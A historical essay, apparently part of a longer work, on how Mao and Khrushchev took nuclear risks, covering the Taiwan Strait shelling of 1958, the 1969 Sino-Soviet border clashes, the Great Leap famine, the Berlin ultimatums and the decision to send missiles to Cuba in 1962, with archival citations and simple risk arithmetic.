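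On the first day the Communists fired 57,000 rounds, more than 25,000 of them in the first two hours, according to Taiwan Today. The garrison suffered nearly 200 casualties, and three of its deputy commanders died. After that, Mao put much of his effort into limiting the fighting. He had made the decision almost alone, the Taipei Times article says, and he worried that the shells might kill American advisers on the island. He even considered warning Washington. When the US Navy began helping the Nationalists supply Jinmen, he forbade his gunners to fire on American ships. He also resisted party hawks who wanted to invade the island, telling them he had to consider how the Americans would react.

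Mao's letters show how closely he managed the shelling. On 13 September, in his *Letter, Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai and Huang Kecheng* (1958), he asked for 200 to 300 scattered shells a day, especially at night, to wear down the garrison's nerves. Chinese and American ambassadors opened talks in Warsaw two days later. At four in the morning on 19 September, Mao told Zhou that the new policy meant staying on the offensive while "remaining reasonable". On 5 October, in his *Letter, Mao Zedong to Huang Kecheng and Peng Dehuai* (1958), he ordered his batteries not to fire a single shell for two days, even if American escorts appeared or the enemy bombed them.

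On 13 October, *Orders from [PRC] Minister of Defense [Peng Dehuai] to Halt the Bombardment* (1958) extended the pause by two weeks. China broke it on 20 October, as the American secretary of state was about to visit Taiwan. Five days later, Peng announced that China would not shell on even-numbered days, so that the garrison could bring in supplies. By then Mao preferred Chiang to keep the islands, because they tied Taiwan to the mainland and made a permanent separation harder. Largely symbolic shelling continued on odd-numbered days until 1979.

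### Whose risk was it?

Khrushchev sent his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to find out what was going on. On 7 September, Zhou Enlai told Gromyko how the Chinese leaders saw a nuclear war over Taiwan. If the Americans used tactical nuclear weapons against China, the Soviet Union would issue a stern warning and stay out. It would strike back with its own weapons only if the Americans used large-yield ones. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter, Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (1958) repeats this scheme.

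The offer was strange because it meant that China would absorb a limited nuclear attack alone. In his *Letter, N. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC Presidium* (1958), Khrushchev told his colleagues that he thought Zhou had made it to see how Moscow would react. Zhou may also have wanted to calm the Soviet leaders so that they would not try to stop the shelling. Either way, the offer put Khrushchev in a difficult position, because the Americans would have less reason to hold back if they learned that Moscow might stand aside. In a letter to the Chinese party on 27 September, Moscow thanked the Chinese for their "nobility" but turned the offer down, saying that an attack on China was an attack on the Soviet Union.

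Khrushchev had already used much the same words to President Eisenhower on 7 September. On 19 September he went further and threatened to answer a nuclear attack on China "with the same means". Craig and Radchenko regard this as a real commitment, unlike his earlier bluster over Suez. But the Warsaw talks had opened four days earlier, so Mao got his clearest nuclear guarantee after the tension had begun to ease.

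The danger had been greater than Mao could know. American military leaders had pressed to use nuclear weapons first against China, accepting that the Soviet Union might retaliate and that millions would die, according to the History News Network's account of pages from a secret 1966 study. Daniel Ellsberg, who had earlier leaked the Pentagon Papers, disclosed the pages. Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons.

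Scholars disagree about how much the American nuclear threat affected Mao. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), which treats the crises of 1954 to 1958 as one, argues that Eisenhower's threats were not needed to prevent escalation and did not deter the Chinese leaders from pursuing their aims. The book chapter *China versus the United States* finds that nuclear weapons directly influenced several Chinese decisions. The order to spare American ships fits both views. Mao had fought the United States in Korea and had good reason to avoid another war with it even without the nuclear threat, and he kept shelling anyway.

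Mao was less reckless than his critics suggest. He picked a small target, kept control of the firing and stopped when he chose. But he controlled only his own side. A stray shell could have sunk an American destroyer, and Eisenhower would then have decided what to do next. Small risks also add up. If each of the 43 days from the first shelling to the October pause had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war, the total risk would have been about 4 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, and Mao had no way of estimating it.

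Mao was risking his ally's safety as well as his own. Khrushchev had to either make a nuclear commitment he had not planned or publicly fail to defend the largest communist state after his own. According to Craig and Radchenko, the episode led him to reconsider how far he should back China, and in 1959 he broke his promise to give Mao a prototype bomb.

### The ambush at Zhenbao, 1969

By November 1968, Mao had a few nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was his enemy. That month he told E. F. Hill, an Australian communist, that with "this little nuclear weaponry" China could not count as a nuclear country and would have to fight any war with conventional arms. In the same conversation, printed in Chen and Wilson's *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, he said the superpowers feared a nuclear war because it might wipe out their own people.

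China and the Soviet Union had been disputing small islands in the Ussuri, a border river. In January 1968, a skirmish on one of them killed four Chinese, and the military leadership ordered commanders to prepare a counterattack, but patrols then thinned out and the chance passed. In August, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow claimed a right to intervene in other socialist states. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) finds that this alarmed Mao, who decided to show that China would fight. He approved a plan to attack at Zhenbao, an uninhabited island about 100 metres from the Chinese bank and 400 from the Soviet one.

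About 300 Chinese soldiers hid on the island overnight. On the morning of 2 March 1969, a smaller group walked towards it across the ice, shouting Maoist slogans. When Soviet border guards came to send them away, as usual, the front row of Chinese soldiers stepped aside and the second row opened fire. At least 31 Soviet soldiers died. Zhou said that China did not want to widen the conflict, and the Chinese soldiers' orders had been to fight quickly and withdraw.

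Mao meant the ambush to discourage further Soviet pressure, but the Soviet leaders saw an unpredictable neighbour attacking a much stronger power. On 15 March they struck back with at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles, about 10,000 artillery rounds and a new rocket launcher they had never used in battle. Lüthi (2012), in *Restoring Chaos to History*, puts the death toll from the two clashes at 30 Chinese and at least 91 Soviets. Mao's 1957 remarks about losing half of mankind, which were supposed to make China look fearless, had helped convince Moscow that China was dangerous. In June, Gerson notes, Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, reminded foreign communists of those remarks.

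Mao quickly saw that he had miscalculated. On the day of the second clash he said China was "now isolated" and that its nuclear bases should prepare for an air attack. He reportedly told the army to stop fighting. Soviet radio was already broadcasting in Chinese about the number and range of Soviet nuclear rockets. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Mao then ordered preparations for talks, but Beijing left two formal Soviet proposals unanswered for weeks. Zhou wrote in April that the Soviet moves were an empty show of strength.

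### Soviet threats and the flight from Beijing

The Chinese leaders became much more frightened in August. On the 13th, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Five days later, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August, the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe similar questions.

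Gerson argues that this news made the Soviet threat credible in Beijing and set off war preparations. The dates only partly support this. Beijing is half a day ahead of Washington, so the order it gave on 27 August to create an air-defence group probably came before the news. A wider mobilisation of the border provinces followed on the 28th. Lüthi says the leaders were already considering such measures when the news arrived. The news probably led them to go further with preparations they had already begun.

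The Chinese had reason to be afraid. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) publishes American documents in which the State Department put the chance of a Soviet attack on the nuclear sites at less than even, still a worrying figure. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed with the department's view that Davydov's question was a mere curiosity. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, said that the Soviet defence minister had wanted to use multi-megaton weapons against China and that another senior officer had warned against it. Gerson nevertheless finds no evidence that the Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks it was trying to force China to negotiate.

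China agreed to a meeting, and Kosygin landed at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou told him that an attack on the nuclear bases would mean war to the bitter end. The two men seemed to reach an understanding, but over the next few days the Chinese leaders came to doubt it. Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. No senior colleague had met his plane in Moscow, which made them wonder whether he spoke for his government. On 16 September, a London newspaper carried an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, about rockets aimed at Chinese nuclear sites. Mao and Zhou compared Kosygin's visit to Japanese diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

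They expected an attack on three separate occasions.

| Expected date | Grounds for expecting an attack | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Kosygin's plane might carry commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia | Troops at the airport, other forces on alert |
| 1 October | The national holiday would be a good time for a surprise | Aircraft dispersed, obstacles on runways, airport workers armed |
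| 19–20 October | The plane bringing Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons | Leaders out of Beijing, missile forces on alert |

When the Soviet Union did not attack on 1 October, China's leaders took this as a sign that an attack was still coming. By this reasoning, no amount of Soviet restraint could have reassured them.

Mao had also made it harder for himself to learn the truth. During the Cultural Revolution he withdrew almost all of China's ambassadors, and in October 1968 he told an Albanian visitor that the foreign ministry should shrink by 90 percent. Lüthi blames this isolation for much of the panic, along with Soviet threats and American silence. Mao and Zhou did not know that Nixon had privately decided not to join the Soviets against China, and they concluded that Washington was backing Moscow and waiting to enter a war late on the winning side.

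Mao also had better advice from four veteran marshals, recently pushed out of policymaking, whom he had asked to study the international situation. In July they judged a large-scale Soviet war against China unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had only one railway to supply its forces in Siberia and could not count on a short campaign. On 17 September they wrote that Moscow might attack but lacked the will to fight a real war. The alarm continued despite their report. They also suggested talking to the Americans, which Mao later did.

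In mid-October, Mao suggested that the leaders leave the capital, saying that "one atom bomb would kill many" if they all stayed there. He went to Wuhan in central China, and his defence minister and chosen successor, Lin Biao, went to Suzhou in the east. Others moved into hardened shelters outside Beijing. Mao had assured Nehru in 1954 that survivors would form new governments, but he was now trying to protect the existing one. This was consistent with his faith in a long guerrilla war, which would need leaders, but hard to reconcile with treating the bomb as a paper tiger.

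### Lin Biao's order

On 18 October, Lin dictated an urgent directive from Suzhou. Staff officers turned his six points into four orders and sent them out under the title "No. 1 Order". Most of the text concerned dispersing tanks and aircraft, making anti-tank weapons and watching the border. One part, which went only to the headquarters of the missile force, was an instruction to prepare for launching. Gerson calls this the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lüthi dates Lin's emergency alert to the army to the 17th.

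Gerson says that Lin acted without Mao's prior approval. Wang Dongxing, the head of Mao's bodyguard, later recalled that Mao was displeased when he read about the order and burned the paper. Lin later fell out with Mao and died in a plane crash while fleeing China in 1971. The party, which had an interest in discrediting him, then portrayed the order as a rehearsal for a coup. Lin's secretary, Zhang Yunsheng, gave a less sinister account, in which Lin was badly frightened and his office reported the order to Mao.

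Mao had approved the war preparations and proposed the evacuation himself, so most of what Lin ordered followed from decisions Mao had already made. The missile alert was a bigger step, and there is no evidence that Mao agreed to it beforehand. But Lin insisted that only Mao could approve a launch, which counts against the idea that Lin was trying to seize control of the weapons. Still, even under a ruler as dominant as Mao, a subordinate could raise the risk of nuclear war before Mao had decided whether to.

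The alert was dangerous whatever Lin intended. It raised the chance of an accident in a force that had never practised an alert in a crisis. Lin's order included a type of missile that was not yet operational, so even he did not know exactly what weapons he had. Nobody appears to have ordered the surprise attack that the Chinese leaders feared, but if Soviet intelligence had seen crews preparing missiles, Moscow might have concluded that China was about to fire and attacked first.

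Lin stayed awake until the Soviet plane landed. The negotiators began work on 20 October, and the fear subsided after a quiet winter on the border.

### The famine of 1959 to 1961

Mao was cautious towards nuclear powers but not in his policies at home, which led to a famine that began while his guns were still shelling Jinmen. The Beidaihe conference of August 1958 endorsed the people's communes, which merged villages into units of thousands of households with common fields and kitchens. Peasants left crops unharvested to make steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials, anxious to please, reported enormous harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on these inflated figures.

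Researchers estimate the famine's death toll by comparing mortality in those years with a normal level. China's official death rate was 10.8 per thousand in 1957. It rose to 12.0 in 1958, 14.6 in 1959 and 25.4 in 1960, then fell to 14.2 in 1961. The excess over the 1957 rate adds up to about 23 deaths per thousand, or roughly 15 million people in a population of about 660 million. But starving villages did not register all their dead, so most researchers give higher estimates. The historian Cao Shuji, working from county records, estimated 32.5 million deaths, the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. A few Chinese writers put the toll below 5 million, but very few demographers accept that.

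Mao knew that something was badly wrong, although his officials misled him about the harvests and he did not set out to starve the peasants. In April 1959, he circulated a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food. He eased some policies that summer, but after Peng Dehuai criticized his policies and was dismissed, Mao began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts, which made honest reporting more dangerous. China exported over 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Mao accepted a serious retreat only in late 1960, and China began importing grain the next year.

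Dikötter quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics of this reading argue that Mao was using starvation as a metaphor for cutting the number of industrial projects. They are probably right about the context, but the case against Mao doesn't depend on that sentence, because he kept to the policy after he had evidence of what it was doing.

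A ruler can therefore avoid nuclear war for reasons that have little to do with how many people it would kill. An American or Soviet attack would have threatened Mao himself, his government and the revolution he had spent his life on. The famine killed mostly peasants in remote villages, while the leaders had enough to eat. It was also easier for Mao to back away from war than to abandon the Great Leap. He could stop shelling Jinmen and call it a clever tactic, but ending the Leap in 1959 would have meant admitting that Peng was right.

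The famine also does not prove that Mao would have accepted a nuclear war. A ruler indifferent to his subjects' deaths may still badly want to survive and keep his state. In 1968, the year before he fled Beijing, Mao told his Albanian visitor that the Soviet people would not rebel unless a famine broke out, though he himself was still in power after China's famine.

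## Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin, 1958 to 1961

On 5 November 1956, while Britain and France were landing troops in Egypt, Moscow sent their prime ministers letters that raised the prospect of an attack on the two countries by "a more powerful state" with every modern weapon. Britain agreed to a ceasefire the next day, and France followed. Historians mostly attribute the ceasefire to money and American pressure. Britain was running out of dollars, and Eisenhower, who opposed the invasion, would not help support the pound until the fighting stopped.

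The timing made it easy for Khrushchev to believe that he had done it. Craig and Radchenko describe how much it annoyed him that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was not convinced. He was still complaining to Nasser about it in April 1959.

### The missile bluff

Khrushchev had suffered no consequences for his Suez threat, and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 allowed him to make a more powerful one. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could, in principle, carry a warhead to America. In July 1958 he told Mao that three or four missiles would finish Turkey and ten would finish Britain, and that he now held America "by the throat". He also boasted that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages.

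Khrushchev had no intercontinental missiles in service until the winter of 1959 to 1960, and then only about a dozen. His General Staff estimated that destroying the United States would take three hundred. He was bluffing about America, but Soviet weapons could certainly have devastated Western Europe. In 1961 he told the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, that he regarded the Italians as hostages.

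Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had the missiles. Newspaper columnists and Democratic politicians, including John F. Kennedy, said that it had pulled far ahead. Khrushchev knew this was false, but the claims did not reassure him. He suspected that the American government was behind them and took them as a sign that militarists were gaining influence in Washington.

### The first ultimatum

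West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, was the part of the old German capital that American, British and French troops had occupied since 1945. East Germans could cross into it on foot and go on to West Germany. According to *The Berlin Crisis, Ukraine, and the 5 Percent Problem* (Radchenko, 2021), some 250,000 people left East Germany in 1957 alone. The young and educated were especially likely to go.

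Khrushchev announced on 10 November 1958 that he would hand the Soviet Union's control functions in Berlin to the East Germans. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, had seen a draft of the speech two days earlier and was reportedly shocked. Selvage's translation of the Polish minutes of their conversation on the day of the speech, in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, shows how little Khrushchev had planned for resistance. He intended to withdraw Soviet officials without negotiating. The Western powers would then have to ask the East Germans for permission to use the roads to Berlin, which would amount to recognising their government.

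One of the Poles said that this was a sound policy as long as it did not cause a war. "War will not result from it," Khrushchev answered. He expected an economic blockade instead. He said things had been different five years earlier because the Soviet Union had lacked the hydrogen bomb and could not reach America. He also predicted that Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, would do little to help the West Germans, but France took the hardest line of the three Western powers.

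On 27 November, Khrushchev formally gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a German peace treaty and turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise, he would sign his own treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes to the city.

Wettig (2006), in *Chruschtschows Berlin-Krise 1958 bis 1963*, calls the ultimatum a solitary decision. The danger was obvious, but among the leaders only Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy premier, dared to voice doubts. The foreign ministry favoured a more cautious policy, but Gromyko, the minister, would not contradict Khrushchev. Khrushchev had ousted his last serious rivals in 1957, and his remaining colleagues let him start the dispute largely on his own, though some of them helped remove him in 1964.

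John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, thought the odds of the Soviets pushing matters to war were less than one in a thousand, provided the West stood firm. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reports that Senator Lyndon Johnson asked what would happen if the Soviets did not give way, and whether that meant pressing the button. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, replied that there would then be no other course. Dulles and Khrushchev were both confident of peace because each expected the other to back down.

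Khrushchev began retreating within weeks. In January 1959 he sent Mikoyan to Washington with the message that the demand was "not an ultimatum". Mikoyan met Dulles for over two hours on the 16th, according to the American record, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959). On 11 February, Khrushchev told the Presidium that some Western troops might stay in West Berlin. Later that month he told Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that the May deadline had no particular significance and could move to June, August or a date the West chose.

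The deadline passed without a treaty. Khrushchev then suggested a summit, and Eisenhower invited him to the United States. Eisenhower did not give up West Berlin, but the visit in September 1959 meant a great deal to Khrushchev because it showed that the Americans accepted him as an equal. He had again gotten something he wanted after making a threat he never carried out.

### From Paris to Vienna

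Khrushchev had high hopes for the four-power summit planned for Paris in May 1960. He had already announced deep cuts in the Soviet army, and in February he proposed to the Presidium that the Soviet Union offer to destroy its missiles if others did the same. Then, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured the pilot. Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight and refused to apologise. Khrushchev, who had called Eisenhower his friend, went to Paris determined to get an apology or wreck the summit, and when he got no apology, he broke it up. Afterwards he sent transcripts to his allies, including Mao, to show that he had defended Soviet honour.

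Kennedy succeeded Eisenhower in January 1961. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, soon warned that a new confrontation over Berlin could bring a "real possibility of world war", according to Kempe's *Berlin 1961*. Thompson added that the East Germans might at least seal the border.

Khrushchev hoped to intimidate Kennedy when they met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. He said that his decision to sign a treaty with East Germany was irrevocable and that the Americans would have to choose between peace and war. Kennedy replied that it would be a cold winter. Kennedy later told a reporter that when he mentioned 70 million people dying in ten minutes, Khrushchev looked at him as if to say "So what?"

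According to the CIA's *Soviet Tactics in the Berlin Crisis* (1961), Khrushchev set the end of the year as the new deadline in speeches on 15 and 21 June. By 8 July he was telling the Yugoslav foreign minister, Koča Popović, that it was not a deadline and that he would keep talking as long as the West did not drag things out.

### The Wall and the 50-megaton test

East Germany could not wait until the end of the year, because too many of its people were leaving. According to a CIA history, it was losing 200,000 to 300,000 people a year from a population of under 16 million. Khrushchev joked to its leader, Walter Ulbricht, that Ulbricht would soon be the only one left, which Ulbricht did not find funny.

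On 25 July, Kennedy announced a military build-up. Khrushchev complained that this was a preliminary declaration of war. On 1 August, he and Ulbricht discussed closing the border. Khrushchev promised to dig in Soviet tanks behind the East German troops on the frontier with West Germany. According to the record in the Digital Archive, he said they would do this "secretly so that the West will notice it".

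East German forces strung barbed wire around West Berlin on 13 August, and a concrete wall later replaced it. The Wall stopped the refugees but left the Western garrisons and their access routes alone, so nobody had to fight over it. Khrushchev expected to take the barrier down once he controlled the whole city, according to Wettig (2011) in *Kulmination der Berlin-Krise (Herbst 1960 bis Herbst 1962)*, a collection of Soviet documents. But he signed no treaty, and in October he dropped the deadline.

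Khrushchev used a nuclear explosion to cover his retreat. On 27 July, he had told John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, that his scientists were pressing him to resume nuclear tests and wanted to try a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had resisted them so far, but that American threats were making this harder. In fact, he had told the Chinese by 5 July, three weeks before Kennedy's speech, that testing would resume, so he was preparing to blame the Americans for a decision he had already made.

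The bomb that Soviet scientists tested on 30 October yielded 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and broke windows in Norway and Finland. Nine days earlier, Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, had announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could do at least as much damage in return. His announcement ended the Soviet missile bluff, and the bomb did not change the nuclear balance.

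### A five percent chance of war

On 26 May 1961, shortly before he left for Vienna, Khrushchev told the Presidium that every undertaking was risky and that this risk was justified. He estimated a "more than 95 percent chance that there won't be a war". Craig and Radchenko note that he gave the same estimate on a number of occasions and call it his rule of thumb.

On 2 July Khrushchev told the British ambassador, Frank Roberts, that it would be ridiculous for 200 million people to die over two million Berliners, according to the CIA's *Public and Private Comments by Khrushchev on US Replies* (1961). The Soviet account of the conversation, the Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation [between] N. S. Khrushchev and F. Roberts* (1961), refers instead to "hundreds of millions" dying for part of a city of two and a half million. In both accounts he expected the Soviet Union to lose tens of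 millions of people.

Taking 200 million as the toll, a five percent chance of war comes to

0.05 × 200,000,000 = 10,000,000 expected deaths,

or four for every inhabitant of West Berlin. Nobody was about to kill those inhabitants. The dispute was about who would govern the roads to their city and whose troops would stand in it. Even at Dulles's one in a thousand, the expected toll is 200,000.

An average like this can mislead, since either nobody would have died or a vast number would. Even a man who expects to gamble only once, and so considers only the 95 percent chance of avoiding war, is making a judgement about values. A five percent chance of war is worth taking only if war would be less than nineteen times as bad (0.95 ÷ 0.05) as getting his way over Berlin would be good. Khrushchev plainly did not think that, since he himself called such a war ridiculous.

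So Khrushchev may not have meant the number literally. He never explained how he arrived at it, and he was using it to persuade colleagues to back his policy. On 4 August he told Warsaw Pact leaders, in the same offhand way, that the odds of a Western economic blockade were "fifty-fifty". He also said different things about war to different audiences.

| Date | Listener | Khrushchev's view of the prospect of war |
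|---|---|---|
| 10 November 1958 | Polish leaders | It will not happen |
| 26 May 1961 | Soviet Presidium | Less than a five percent chance |
| 2 July 1961 | British ambassador | Certain if the West tries to force its way into Berlin |
| 8 July 1961 | Yugoslav foreign minister | The West will "swallow" a separate treaty |
| 27 July 1961 | Kennedy's disarmament adviser | It seems inevitable, because the treaty will be signed |
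| 4 August 1961 | Warsaw Pact leaders | Possible, because America is "barely governed" |
| 7 August 1961 | Argentine ambassador | He is confident there will be no war |

Khrushchev was gloomiest with the British and the Americans, whom he wanted to frighten. His remarks to the Presidium and to his allies are better evidence of what he believed, because he had good reason to reassure those listeners and still admitted some doubt. He told the Presidium that American decisions followed no logic and came from pressure groups and chance. In August, according to the Wilson Center's *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries* (1961), he compared the US Senate to a medieval Russian assembly whose members settled disputes by pulling each other's beards. The five percent figure looks like a rough expression of real unease about the Americans, which he either had not felt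 or had hidden when he spoke to the Poles in 1958.

### Why he took the risk

Khrushchev often explained the dispute in terms of prestige. He told Roberts that the two sides agreed at heart about Germany and that only prestige divided them. He told McCloy that he had promised a treaty so often that he had made an "advance payment" on it, and that dropping it would look like surrender. Prestige explains his behaviour in 1960 and 1961 well, when he could not find a dignified way out. It explains 1958 less well, because he had put most of that prestige at stake himself by issuing the ultimatum.

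East Germany's weakness explains more about how the crisis began. Four days after the speech of November 1958, the American, British and French ambassadors in Moscow agreed that it was most likely prompted by concern about East Germany's internal decline and West Germany's growing military strength. Alpha History reproduces the American telegram, which rejects the West German ambassador's theory that Khrushchev wanted to strengthen his position before a party congress. East Germany's weakness also explains Khrushchev's urgency in 1961. He told his allies that August that if East Germany collapsed, the West German army would move up to the Polish border. Once the Wall stopped the refugees, he lost interest in the treaty fairly quickly. By January 1962 he was telling the Presidium that the bone was out of his throat and in the West's.

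But a government losing its population can close its border, as East Germany eventually did, without threatening nuclear war. Khrushchev tried an ultimatum first because he was confident that the West would yield. He thought Suez had shown that nuclear threats worked, and he thought Soviet missiles had made them work against America too. Without that confidence, the refugees and the wounded pride probably would not have led him to issue an ultimatum. By August 1961 he was less confident, though he told his allies that the risk was "indispensable". He also worried that the West would increase its pressure if it thought he was bluffing, and he was bluffing about the intercontinental missiles.

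### Whether he could have stopped in time

Craig and Radchenko argue that the gamble was less reckless than it looks because Khrushchev never meant to see it through. He had concluded by 1956 that nobody could win a nuclear war. He made threats and started crises, but he looked for a way out whenever war became a serious possibility. He did this twice over Berlin, with the Mikoyan mission and with the Wall. On this view, the five percent risk applied to a policy he announced several times but never carried out.

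His record supports them, though fear of nuclear war was not the only thing holding him back. Wettig's documents suggest that he also avoided a confrontation because East Germany could not have survived a West German trade embargo. Khrushchev reckoned that a blockade was at least ten times as likely as a war. He might have backed down to protect supplies of coal and steel even if he had feared nuclear war less.

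The weakness in their argument is that stopping was not entirely up to Khrushchev. Radchenko himself notes in his 2021 essay that nobody could tell whether the chance of war was really five percent, or guarantee that a clash would stay small once it had begun. If Khrushchev had signed the treaty, East German guards would have decided which American trucks to turn back, and American officers would have decided whether to drive on. He had told Roberts that Soviet troops would meet any attempt to break through, and Fanfani that the response would be nuclear from the start. Western governments could not know that he privately intended to stop before that point, and he had spent three years trying to convince them that he would not.

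Brinkmanship depends on that danger, and Khrushchev could not have removed it without weakening his threat. If the Americans had been certain that he could and would always stop in time, they could have ignored him.

In late October 1961, after the Wall had supposedly settled the dispute over Berlin, East German border guards began demanding papers from American officials crossing into East Berlin. The Americans brought up tanks to assert their right to pass, and the Soviets responded with their own. The tanks faced each other within easy firing range at Checkpoint Charlie for most of a day, until the two governments agreed to pull them back gradually.

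## Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba, 1962

Seven months after the tanks pulled back from Checkpoint Charlie, Khrushchev proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. He had bluffed over Berlin with intercontinental missiles he barely had, but he did send missiles to Cuba. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had defeated a landing by CIA-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Khrushchev believed the landing had been a trial run for a full American invasion.

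### The decision of May 1962

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he thought of putting missiles in Cuba while visiting Bulgaria in mid-May. He proposed it to the Presidium on 21 May, the day after he returned. The official notes, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), are only a few lines long. They cover how to help Cuba "remain firm", then a defence treaty and nuclear missiles under Soviet command. Khrushchev said, "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it," and called the plan "an offensive policy". According to Weapons and Warfare, he meant to tell Kennedy about the missiles after the American congressional elections in November, when he thought the president would find them easier to accept.

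Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Washington in 1959 to soften the Berlin ultimatum, objected. According to HistoryNet, he told Khrushchev that the Americans would easily spot the launchers because Cuba's thin palms gave so little cover. He said they would bomb the sites and probably kill Soviet soldiers, and asked what Moscow would do then. He repeated the warning over the next few days, until Khrushchev told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore." Khrushchev said they would ask Castro and then decide.

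The Presidium met again on 24 May. By then the General Staff had written a plan, Operation Anadyr. *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) describes it using files that the Russian Defence Ministry released in May 2022. The plan was to send 36 medium-range R-12 missiles, 24 longer-range R-14s and about 44,000 troops to Cuba. The R-14s could have reached the whole continental United States, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Soviet generals had never sent a missile division overseas, and their planners had about three days to work out how to do it.

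Colonel General Semyon Ivanov (1962), in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum*, recorded that every member of the Presidium spoke, including Mikoyan, and that they approved the plan "entirely and unanimously", provided Castro agreed. Khrushchev wrote "agree" at the top of the plan, and fifteen other leaders signed below. Radchenko and Zubok think Khrushchev collected the signatures so that nobody could disown the operation if it failed.

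The notes record no answer to Mikoyan's question about what Moscow would do if the Americans found the missiles. They are too short to prove that nobody discussed it, but the Presidium had no plan ready when the Americans did find them in October. The notes also don't record anyone asking why the deployment had to be secret. The United States had openly agreed with Turkey and Italy to put missiles there, and Castro could have signed a similar agreement in public. The leaders also approved the deployment before sending anyone to Cuba to see whether it would work.

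### Why he wanted missiles there

Defending Cuba has the best documentary support of the motives historians have proposed. The notes of 21 May, months before the crisis, begin with it. On 22 October, while waiting for Kennedy to speak, Khrushchev told his colleagues that he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the United States over Cuba. By then he had reason to make the operation sound defensive, but he was speaking privately to men who had approved it. Thomas Blanton, reviewing a history of the crisis for the National Security Archive, considers the Cubans' constant fear of invasion good evidence that Khrushchev's explanation was more than propaganda.

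But the goal of defending Cuba explains why Khrushchev sent troops better than it explains why he sent missiles. With more than 40,000 Soviet troops on the island, any American invasion would have meant war with the Soviet Union. A much smaller Western garrison had protected West Berlin in the same way, without missiles of its own.

Soviet weakness in long-range missiles helps explain the rest. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* estimates that in a first salvo the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 250. The 40 launchers planned for Cuba would have raised the Soviet figure to about 290, still less than a tenth of the American one. But they would have greatly increased the number of missiles that could reach the United States, since Khrushchev had only a few dozen that could do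 so from Soviet territory. Missiles in Cuba were an inexpensive way to back up his old boasts, which the Americans had publicly exposed in October 1961.

Khrushchev also wanted the Americans to treat him as an equal. He told the Presidium that American missile bases surrounded the Soviet Union and had deterred it. He expected the Americans to tolerate Soviet missiles nearby, as he had tolerated theirs. Radchenko and Zubok give this resentment considerable weight. They add that he feared China would challenge his leadership of world communism if Cuba were lost.

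Khrushchev later gave up every missile in Cuba in return for a promise not to invade the island, and he tried hard to get the American missiles out of Turkey. Those were obsolete, but their removal would have let him call the deal a fair exchange. The terms suggest that Cuba and equal treatment mattered more to him than the missile count, though they aren't proof, because he was retreating and had to take what he could get.

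### The palm trees

Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, reached Cuba on 29 May disguised as an agricultural engineer called Petrov. He was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and he came back convinced that palm trees would hide the missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeats a stranger version, in which he thought the missiles could pass for palm trees because they were straight like the trunks.

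Khrushchev met his commanders in June. Aleksei Dementyev, a Soviet military adviser who had come from Cuba, began to say that nobody could hide the missiles from American U-2 spy planes. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, kicked him under the table.

Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, landed in Cuba on 12 July and soon saw the problem from a helicopter. His officers measured the groves. Statsenko (1962), in *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division*, gives about 50 palms to the hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres across. He concluded that they covered one-sixteenth of the ground, which is right for the widest crowns:

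50 × π × 2² ≈ 628 square metres out of 10,000.

Tree crowns three metres across would cover only about 1/28 of the ground. Each battalion had to conceal launch pads, cranes, fuel trucks and tents spread over six to ten square kilometres.

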